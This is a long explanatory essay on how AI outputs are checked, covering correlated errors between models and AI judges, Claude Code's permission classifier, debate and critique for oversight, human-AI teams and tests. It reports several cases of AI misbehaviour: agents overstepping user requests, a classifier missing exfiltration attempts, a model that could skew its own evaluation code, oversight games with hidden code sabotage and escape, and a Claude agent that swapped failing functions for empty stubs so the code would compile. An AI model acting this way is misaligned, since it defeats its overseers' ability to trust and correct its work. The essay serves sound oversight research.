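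### When the author and the checker make the same mistake

Most of the bugs in these benchmarks were probably human mistakes, since many of the code changes predate coding agents. An AI reviewer may do worse on code written by a similar model, because the two may have the same weaknesses. The size of the drop depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

Let p be the chance that the author gets an item wrong, and q the chance that the checker misjudges it. If the two err independently, the chance that both err on the same item is pq. In general it is

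chance that both err = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

where r is the correlation between their errors. To see why, score each error as 1 and each success as 0. The average product of the two scores is the chance that both err, and their covariance is that chance minus pq. Correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)). Rearranging gives the formula.

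If a model and its checker are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance that both err on the same change is 1% when the correlation between their errors (r) is 0 and 5.5% when r is 0.5. Out of 1,000 changes, 100 are faulty. An independent checker accepts 10 of them and the correlated one accepts 55, so the miss rate rises from 10% to 55%. Both checkers judge 90% of all changes correctly, so a manager who knows only their accuracy can't tell them apart.

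How strongly the checker's errors correlate with the agent's probably depends on the kind of fault. If the agent typed the wrong variable name, even the same model might well catch it on a second reading. If the agent lacked the information that tax rules require an address on every invoice, a checker that also lacks it will approve the change however often it reads it.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

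Two good models often agree because both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. In one set of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set, covering 349 models and questions that usually had nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

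Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the two best models may therefore get two that fail on the same questions.

Some of this agreement has other explanations. Certain wrong options are more plausible than others, and people choose them too. If the answer key is wrong, models that give the correct answer will all be marked wrong for the same choice, which would make the most accurate models look the most alike. Farrag's corrections show that labeling errors can distort results considerably, but such errors probably explain only part of a gap this large.

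Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the key for grading another's. The model supplying the key, or judge, overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60. Both are wrong on 18 questions, and on 11 of those they give the same wrong answer, so the judge marks it correct. On 2 other questions, the judge marks the weaker model's correct answer wrong. The weaker model therefore scores 69 instead of 60.

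The error goes the other way for a stronger model. If it gets 90 answers right, including 12 that the judge gets wrong, it loses those 12 marks because the judge can't recognise an answer better than its own. It gains perhaps 5 for mistakes it shares with the judge and ends up with 83. A judge like this makes the weaker and stronger models look closer than they are.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that mark written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. To measure how similar two models are, they adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

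similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of ten-option questions would agree on about 81% of them. If they agree on 90% instead, their similarity score is (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how sure the models were.

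Nine judge models marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, and the researchers measured each model's accuracy using a multiple-choice version with known answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy (the remaining correlations between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

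Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They point out that this is a correlation, and that their multiple-choice questions are unlike most real uses of these models. The models they tested are also old by now.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, also looked at newer models and found links between recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their test assumes that a shared failure on an easy question is stronger evidence of a link, because unrelated models might both fail a hard one. For each question, given its difficulty, they estimate each model's chance of failing and multiply the two models' chances to predict how often both would fail if they were independent. They then add up the shared failures beyond that prediction, giving more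 weight to easy questions.

A judge tended to approve more of another model's wrong answers when this test showed greater dependence between the two. The rank correlation was about 0.5 on business and law questions and about 0.45 on maths problems. The study used only three judges, but the maths result is useful because those answers were not multiple choice. No comparable study seems to have measured how often a coding agent and an AI reviewer make the same mistake in a real pull request.

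### Why adding more judges helps little

If one judge shares too many of the author's mistakes, a team might ask several and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The paper estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

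where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the judges are independent, averaging k votes divides the variance by k. If they are correlated, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ, so the panel is worth that many times fewer votes.

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges together were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The first five provided 1.96 of these, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

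Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the errors are debatable. But that disagreement doesn't explain why all nine models would depart from the majority in the same direction.

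Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in code review. Combining several passes or agents raised the detection rate by an average of 2.8 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 3.68. Three reviews by different models did slightly worse than three by the same model. Asking one agent for a more comprehensive review helped most models more than combining reviews did, with little change in cost.

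Their figures also allow a rough comparison with people. Human reviewers missed about half of the known bugs and Claude Opus 5 missed 28.1%. If those misses were independent, about 14% of the bugs would get past both, but 17.9% did. By the joint-error formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, less than half of what Kohli found between models, though the tasks are very different. The true correlation is probably higher, because the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody ever found.

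A judge with a different design doesn't necessarily make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied two models that write no text and return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Ordinary model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much and were often no more accurate. On the errors each cheaper model was most confident about, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time for one model and 86.5% for the other, about twice the rate expected if the errors were independent.

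The human raters had disagreed on many of these items, and they may have followed conventions that none of the models had learned. If so, adding a second judge wouldn't help, because it wouldn't have learned those conventions either. Sending the cheap model's uncertain cases to an ordinary judge saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

Weighting the votes can help a little. When Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges that depended on each other or on the model under review, accuracy rose from 84.7% under majority voting to 88.2%. But weighting the judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1%, so accounting for dependence added almost nothing.

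### A checker that sees different information

The permission classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is itself a Claude model, so it presumably shares many of the agent's blind spots. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. It therefore has to compare the agent's actions with the user's request without seeing the agent's justification for them. When Anthropic let the classifier see everything, it did worse on a test of actions that went beyond the user's request.

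The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage, instructed to block when in doubt, blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage reasons through only the blocked actions and releases most of them. In 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

The classifier also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it leaves out overstepping that nobody noticed. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company.

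In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request may not mean that it can overwrite the project's history. People could also disagree about some of these cases, so better knowledge of commands would not fix them.

If one action in 1,000 oversteps, 10,000 actions contain ten such cases. The classifier would stop about eight of them, along with 40 harmless actions. Blocking those harmless actions is tolerable because a blocked agent usually tries another way. Anthropic considers the classifier a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off the prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who checks every action carefully. Few testers blocked the dangerous command in its later experiment, so there are probably not many such careful checkers.

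### When a model helps to build its own test

A check can also lose its independence before any judge evaluates an answer. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation software. Under time pressure, staff also used the model to analyse results and fix problems.

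Anthropic acknowledged that a model with harmful aims could influence the measurement of its own capabilities in this way. It judged the risk small for Opus 4.6 because it considered such aims unlikely under its current training methods and had found no evidence of them. The second reason is partly circular, because Anthropic presumably relied in part on evaluations that the model had helped maintain. The first reason does not depend on the results of those evaluations, and Anthropic also drew on outside testers and studies of the model's internal workings.

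The model could distort the results without having harmful aims. If it misunderstood what a test is supposed to measure and "repaired" the scoring code to match, it would make the same mistake when taking the test, and the mistake wouldn't show in the score. A person reviewing the repair could catch this, but Anthropic warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The same risk exists on a smaller scale wherever an agent writes both a change and the tests for it.

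### When a second model adds evidence

A model with different training is more likely to notice what the first one missed, but it can also make the final answers less accurate. In *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), one model answered questions that contained a misleading hint, and a second model read its reasoning and gave the final answer. When the hint was a supposed expert opinion, the first model alone was right 66.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.8% with GPT-4o as the checker but fell to 50.0% with Kimi-K2.5, even though Kimi-K2.5 was right 82.0% of the time when it answered the same questions alone.

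When the hint was the user's own opinion, GPT-4o made the results slightly worse, while a third model, GLM-5, raised accuracy from 65.5% to 89.0%. So a model that answers questions well doesn't necessarily check answers well. Wang and colleagues also conclude that a checker from the same family helps less, but their evidence is weak because that test started from a much smaller model.

Running the code gives a checker evidence that doesn't depend on either model's judgment. The AI reviewers in Yang and colleagues' study did this in only about 8% of their steps. In one case, Claude Opus 5 installed the necessary development tools, tested the build, and proved that the finished program was missing a required file. Farrag cites a study in which five of six model reviewers rejected fewer acceptable changes when they had official test results. In another study, simply telling two judges that all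 the tests had passed made no significant difference.

A team needs to test any checker on cases whose correct answers are already known. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pairing of model and judge separately, since a judge that is strict with one model's answers may be lenient with another's. The cases should include mistakes the team's own agent has made, because planted bugs may not include the kinds that the agent and its checker would both miss.

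A team needs a fair number of known faults to measure how often a checker misses them. A checker that catches all 50 faults in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 6%, and it would have to catch all of 300 to lower that to about 1%. The team also has to repeat the test when it upgrades either model, since Yang and colleagues found that newer models often missed some bugs that older ones had caught. A software company can collect known faults from its past bug reports. Research groups will find this harder, because it can take an expert days to show that one paper is wrong.

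## Does AI assistance make people better checkers?

A model too unreliable to approve work on its own may still help a person decide. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable model answered hard questions much better than the model did alone or they did without it. Later experiments with more structured help have had mixed results.

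### Three ways to help

The manager who received the analysis of payment letters could not easily tell that the agent had removed 350 unpaid invoices. A model could help her in three ways.

In critique, a model reads the analysis and lists possible faults, each attached to a passage. One comment might be that step 4 removes the customers who never paid. The manager then decides which comments are right.

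In debate, one model argues for the new letter and another for the old one, and after a few rounds the manager picks a side. The model defending the old letter has a reason to bring up the missing invoices, so she doesn't have to find them herself. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, assuming that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

In decomposition, a model splits the question into parts that she can check, such as how many invoices each group contained, how many of them went into the average, and what happened to the others. She could answer each from the company's records. But if the parts cover only whether the averages and the interest are correct, she will confirm every part and still approve the wrong letter.

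### Critique

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, planted subtle bugs in it, and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. To keep the bugs from being too easy, they checked that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the code. Because they knew what was wrong with it, they could tell a useful critique from one that only sounded good. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions to reward CriticGPT during training.

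CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own rather than planted, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time.

The critic also invented faults that were not there. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a false one. To control this, the researchers had the model write 28 versions of each critique and picked the one with the highest total of

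predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which miss fewer real problems but report more that don't exist. The researchers did not know which balance between these errors was best for the people who would read the critiques.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer invented faults and trivial complaints. Contractors working alone included the fewest. Those who had the model's comments mainly filtered what it had found, often deleting comments and less often adding their own.

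The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, raters who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters without a critique marked down 6% of these answers. But the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and some raters may have accepted a critique that was wrong.

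The code was short and fitted in one file, so these results are weak evidence about a pull request that changes 90 files. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, a 2026 study of real pull requests, ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested. It raised many other issues, and about 40% of these were meaningful, but a reviewer would have to read them all to find those. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that adopted AI suggestions increased the code's size and complexity more than adopted human suggestions did, which can give reviewers more to read later. There seems to be no recent trial of whether critiques from current models help people find more bugs in large changes.

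### Debate

The best result for debate comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges got a question about a science-fiction story they had not read, along with one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of a model that had the full story each defended one answer for three rounds, in up to 150 words per round. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story. For comparison, other judges took part in a consultancy, in which a single model argued for one answer, which was right half the time.

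| Help given to the judge | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then selected the most persuasive arguments from many attempts. When models were the judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate decisions, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one, but more persuasive consultants led to less accurate decisions, because nobody contradicted them. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations.

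The verified quotations are probably essential because, as the researchers point out, the debater with the wrong answer could otherwise make up a story in which it was right. The debaters differed from the judges only in having read the text. An AI system that reasons better than its reviewer is a harder case, because the reviewer might see all the evidence and still not follow the argument.

Human trials since then have found smaller benefits. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it. With a consultancy, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

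*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, in five experiments with 507 people. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and about half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell slightly after a consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

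The gain from debate is large, but accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing. The final scores for debate and consultancy are only nine points apart, which could be chance in groups of roughly 90 and 80 people. When small groups of judges voted after the debate, with more weight given to confident members, the group's answer was right 65.3% of the time. Having judges discuss the debate with each other didn't help.

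Debate still helped judges when the model was stronger, but they ended up far less accurate than in 2024. The trials differ in too many ways to blame the stronger model. A more likely reason is that Khan's judges could rely on quotations, whereas Carro's debaters had no special source to quote from.

### When the system is more capable than its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight will fare as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play games in which one model, the overseer, tries to catch or stop another. From the results, they gave every model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for each role. If the overseer's rating is O and the other system's is S, then

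chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a system 200 points ahead leaves the overseer 24%, and one 400 points ahead leaves it 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To relate them to general ability, the researchers used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the model plays as well as possible. If the overseer's line is steeper than the system's, oversight gets easier when both improve equally in general ability.

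They also considered a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. This makes each gap in ability smaller, but every check has to succeed. If three checks each succeed 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. The table gives the estimated chance of success with the best number of links when the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability.

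| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify one secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. At this gap, the debate has added almost nothing.

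These percentages predict real failures poorly. In Wargames, another model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, and describing an escape well is different from carrying one out. Humans could often easily spot the hidden malfunctions. More capable models did better at Backdoor Code mainly because their sabotaged programs more often worked as intended, and they were no better at hiding the sabotage. All the models are also old now.

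The games suggest that the answer depends on the task. In Debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters' ratings hardly changed, but in Backdoor Code the attacker gained more. No people took part, though, and a human reviewer's ability doesn't rise with each new model. If an agent gets better at producing convincing errors and the reviewer doesn't get better at finding them, the formula implies that her chances of catching them will keep falling unless her tools improve.

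### Decomposition and suggested answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested decomposition on questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about. The model split each question into about nine parts, answered them, and passed the 20% of parts it was least confident about to a person. It then combined all the answers into one.

This raised accuracy by 10 points on factual questions that needed a web search and by 25 points on questions about long texts. But people received only 0.5% of the parts of the long-text questions, so they can't have contributed much to that gain. On advanced science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions from eight sources.

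Decomposition did not help people judge whether an AI system was being deceptive. If a suspicious conversation was about gardening, the model generated subtasks for checking the gardening advice. None of the subtasks covered whether the system was behaving suspiciously, so even a careful person had no chance to report it.

Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy on the difficult questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. People improved mostly by giving the model's correct answers. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

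In October, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) repeated this work on a larger scale, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions on topics such as unsafe plans, deceptive behaviour and false claims. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time without help. With a version of decomposition run by a Gemini model, they were right 64.5% of the time, which looks like a modest success.

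AI assistance looks worse on the questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, which were about 366 of every 1,000. People without help answered 132 of these correctly, and people with help only about 80. Overall accuracy still rose because people with help also avoided mistakes on questions that Gemini got right. When a different model showed people three possible answers, their accuracy on the questions that model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

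The AI help raised overall accuracy, which benefits a company that would otherwise have no AI. But it hurt a company that wants a person to catch an AI system's errors, because people were most useful where they disagreed with the model. The raters also approved more unsafe plans with help. They correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without it, and 81.2% or 84.9% with it, depending on the method.

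Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. On some questions, the models that helped people lacked the web search that the benchmarked models had, so poor advice explains part of the damage there. But over-reliance probably explains much of it, since both studies found the same pattern. There was also little decomposition in one set of questions about different cultures, where the model had already filled in 96% of the parts. People were mostly approving its answers, which encourages the automation bias that decomposition might prevent.

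### Is a team better than its best member?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g divides the difference in performance by the spread of scores, so that results from different tasks can be compared. Part of the loss may be an artefact, because taking the higher of two noisy scores slightly overestimates the better performance.

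The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's (g = −0.54). One group of experiments used the same setup for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

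Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI. If that is right, AI assistance will help experienced reviewers on code they know well but do less for people approving work beyond their ability.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an October update by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and people did small audits. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could test the second result. Teams that divided the work tended to do better, but the studies differed in many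 other ways, so dividing the work may not be the reason.

Average accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. A person who lowers a team's accuracy by two points could still be worth having if she catches the one command that would delete a database. But a company can't assume she will without measuring how many serious errors she catches.

### A success in breast screening

The clearest case of AI helping people check better comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the ordinary programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and supported them in detecting cancer (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

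Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it. According to the medical reference service Epocrates, both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the higher detection rate did not come with many more false alarms.

They also did less reading. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis of the trial found workload fell by 44%. If that figure counts readings, 100 mammograms needed about 112 readings instead of 200, so only about 12 got a second reader. The software selected the images where a second reading was most likely to matter, but a person still looked at every image.

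The researchers could measure the gain because most missed cancers eventually come to light. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The share detected at screening is then

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

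Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers, and only a little from a fall in the number that turned up later. That fall, from 93 women to about 82, could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been caught years before they would have caused symptoms, which is valuable if early treatment works better. Others might never have caused harm. Telling these apart takes more than two years of good follow-up.

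The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it shows that AI helped radiologists but not that radiologists with AI did better than AI alone. This fits the meta-analyses, in which AI usually helped people.

A software company could run a similar trial by randomly assigning changes to reviewers with and without an assistant, then tracing later failures back to the changes that caused them. This would be harder than in medicine, because many software faults never cause a traceable failure. For a research paper or business analysis, there may be no later event that reveals a mistake.

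### When help only makes people more confident

An assistant can make people more confident in an answer without making them more accurate. In the COVID-19 trial, hearing a single model argue for one answer tended to raise people's confidence whether or not they were right. The description of an agent's pull request is similarly one-sided, because it explains why the change is good and nobody argues against it. A company could ask a second model to make the best case for rejecting the change, citing specific lines or test results. That would be closer to debate, but nobody seems to have tested it with human code reviewers.

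Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy after debates, although how good a guide depended on the evidence. Khan and colleagues found that judges were at least 75% sure on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, even people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right only 75% of the time.

Which sentences an assistant gives people to check also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind test in which people rated 1,918 sentences from AI answers as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Giving people just those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised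 overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried ten kinds of help on the difficult sentences. When people saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies people judged about 85% of the difficult sentences correctly.

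This worked for two reasons that may not hold elsewhere. The AI's confidence was a fairly good sign of when it was wrong, whereas in Xu and colleagues' tests it was useless for spotting deception. People could also judge a quotation for themselves. In code review, the equivalent would be a failing test or a log showing 350 missing invoices, which a reviewer can check without relying on the model's assessment.

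As the raters became better at the task, the quotations stopped helping them, and the AI's verdicts made them less accurate than they were without help. A company that tries out an assistant on new reviewers would therefore need to test it again once they have had some practice.

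## What can tests and formal proofs settle without a human reader?

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the test's author expects. For the invoicing program, a test might create an invoice for a customer who has no postal address and confirm that the program doesn't crash. A computer can repeat the test after every change, applying the same standard each time.

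Passing a test gives no direct information about untested inputs, and testing every input is rarely possible. A routine that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion a second. Programmers therefore test some typical inputs and a few awkward ones, such as an empty list, and assume that the program handles the rest the same way.

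### A million lines that nobody read in full

One engineer relied mainly on tests when he translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He supervised up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and they finished in 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

The old version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. At 400 lines an hour, the rough limit for careful reading, one person would need about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, to read it. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 63 working weeks. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, enough to take a person more than three hours to read.

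Sumner compared much of the old and new code side by side, but he could not have read it all, so he used Bun's existing tests. These were written in TypeScript, a different language from either version, so they worked on both. On Linux they made 1,386,826 comparisons between actual and expected results. Sumner merged the change after the whole suite passed on six combinations of operating system and processor, and after he confirmed that the tests were really running.

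The Rust compiler provided another check. It rejects many programs that would use memory after releasing it, a mistake that caused many of Bun's old crashes. Two further copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong.

An agent can pass a check without doing the work. When Sumner told Claude to make every part of the program compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins that compiled. Sumner, who was watching the output, told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject such workarounds. The compiler alone could not have caught the stand-ins, though the tests would probably have exposed many of them later.

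By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line added a file to a list and checked that this had worked. Rust removes such checks from the version users get, and this removed the addition too. Another fault made Bun crash on certain text with an odd number of bytes, where the old version had ignored the last byte. A tired reader could easily have approved both lines, and evidently no test covered them.

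Nineteen faults in a million lines is very few, about one per 53,000 lines, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. But both numbers include only the bugs that people found. The team later ran parts of Bun on 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 more fixes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has reason to present the project well. The new version was in real use before its official release, since Claude Code had run on it from 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the unreleased version number in his own copy of Claude Code.

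Tests work unusually well for checking a program translated into another language because the new program's results can be compared with the old one's, whereas for a new feature someone must first decide what the right result is.

### Why maintainers reject changes that pass

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, measured how much less often agent-written code changes win a reviewer's approval than pass the tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source projects that counts a fault as fixed if the agent's change passes a set of tests. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, reviewed 296 agent-written changes without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed some of the original human changes, all of which the projects had merged at the time.

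The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so either their decisions were fairly inconsistent or their standards had changed. METR allowed for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and about half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

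Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions, but The Decoder emphasises that many were more serious, because the change did not fix the fault or broke something else. The tests rarely failed a good change. When maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 of the faults, they found a good change for only one fault. Failing the tests was therefore much stronger evidence against a change than passing them was in its favour.

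The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human authors normally get. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and current models probably do better. The study gives only weak evidence on whether the gap is growing, because the trend is no longer significant when the comparison includes only the best model at each date.

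FrontierCode, a later benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, tries to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a change. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building its tasks. The benchmark grades a change on several criteria besides correct behaviour, including whether it protects against faults returning.

### When the agent writes its own tests

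Suppose the agent writes code that mistakenly leaves the address off an invoice, and a test that expects an invoice without one. The test passes because it and the code share the same mistake. The problem is worse if the agent copies its code's output into the test as the expected result, since the test will then pass whether or not that output is correct.

Such tests still have some value because they will catch later changes that accidentally alter the program's behaviour. A team can also check how sensitive the tests are by running a new test on the old code, where it should fail, or by planting small faults in the new code and counting how many the tests detect (mutation testing). But neither check would reveal that the address was mandatory.

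Tests can check an agent's code independently only if the expected results come from somewhere other than the agent. Bun's tests were good evidence partly because they existed before the translation began. Similarly, an accountant who has never read code could write out five correct invoices before the agent starts on an invoicing program.

### How a formal proof covers every case

A formal proof can cover all inputs at once. It has a statement of what is true, a proof, and a small program, called the kernel, that checks each step. Here is a complete example in Lean:

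```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

`Nat` means the natural numbers, which in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first line names the theorem and states that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The second line proves it by applying an earlier theorem, `Nat.add_comm`, to a and b. The kernel looks up the earlier theorem, substitutes a and b, and confirms that the result matches the new statement. It has checked the earlier theorem in the same way, and so on back to the definition of addition and the basic rules of logic. If the plus signs were minus signs, the statement would be false and a sound kernel would reject every attempt to prove it.

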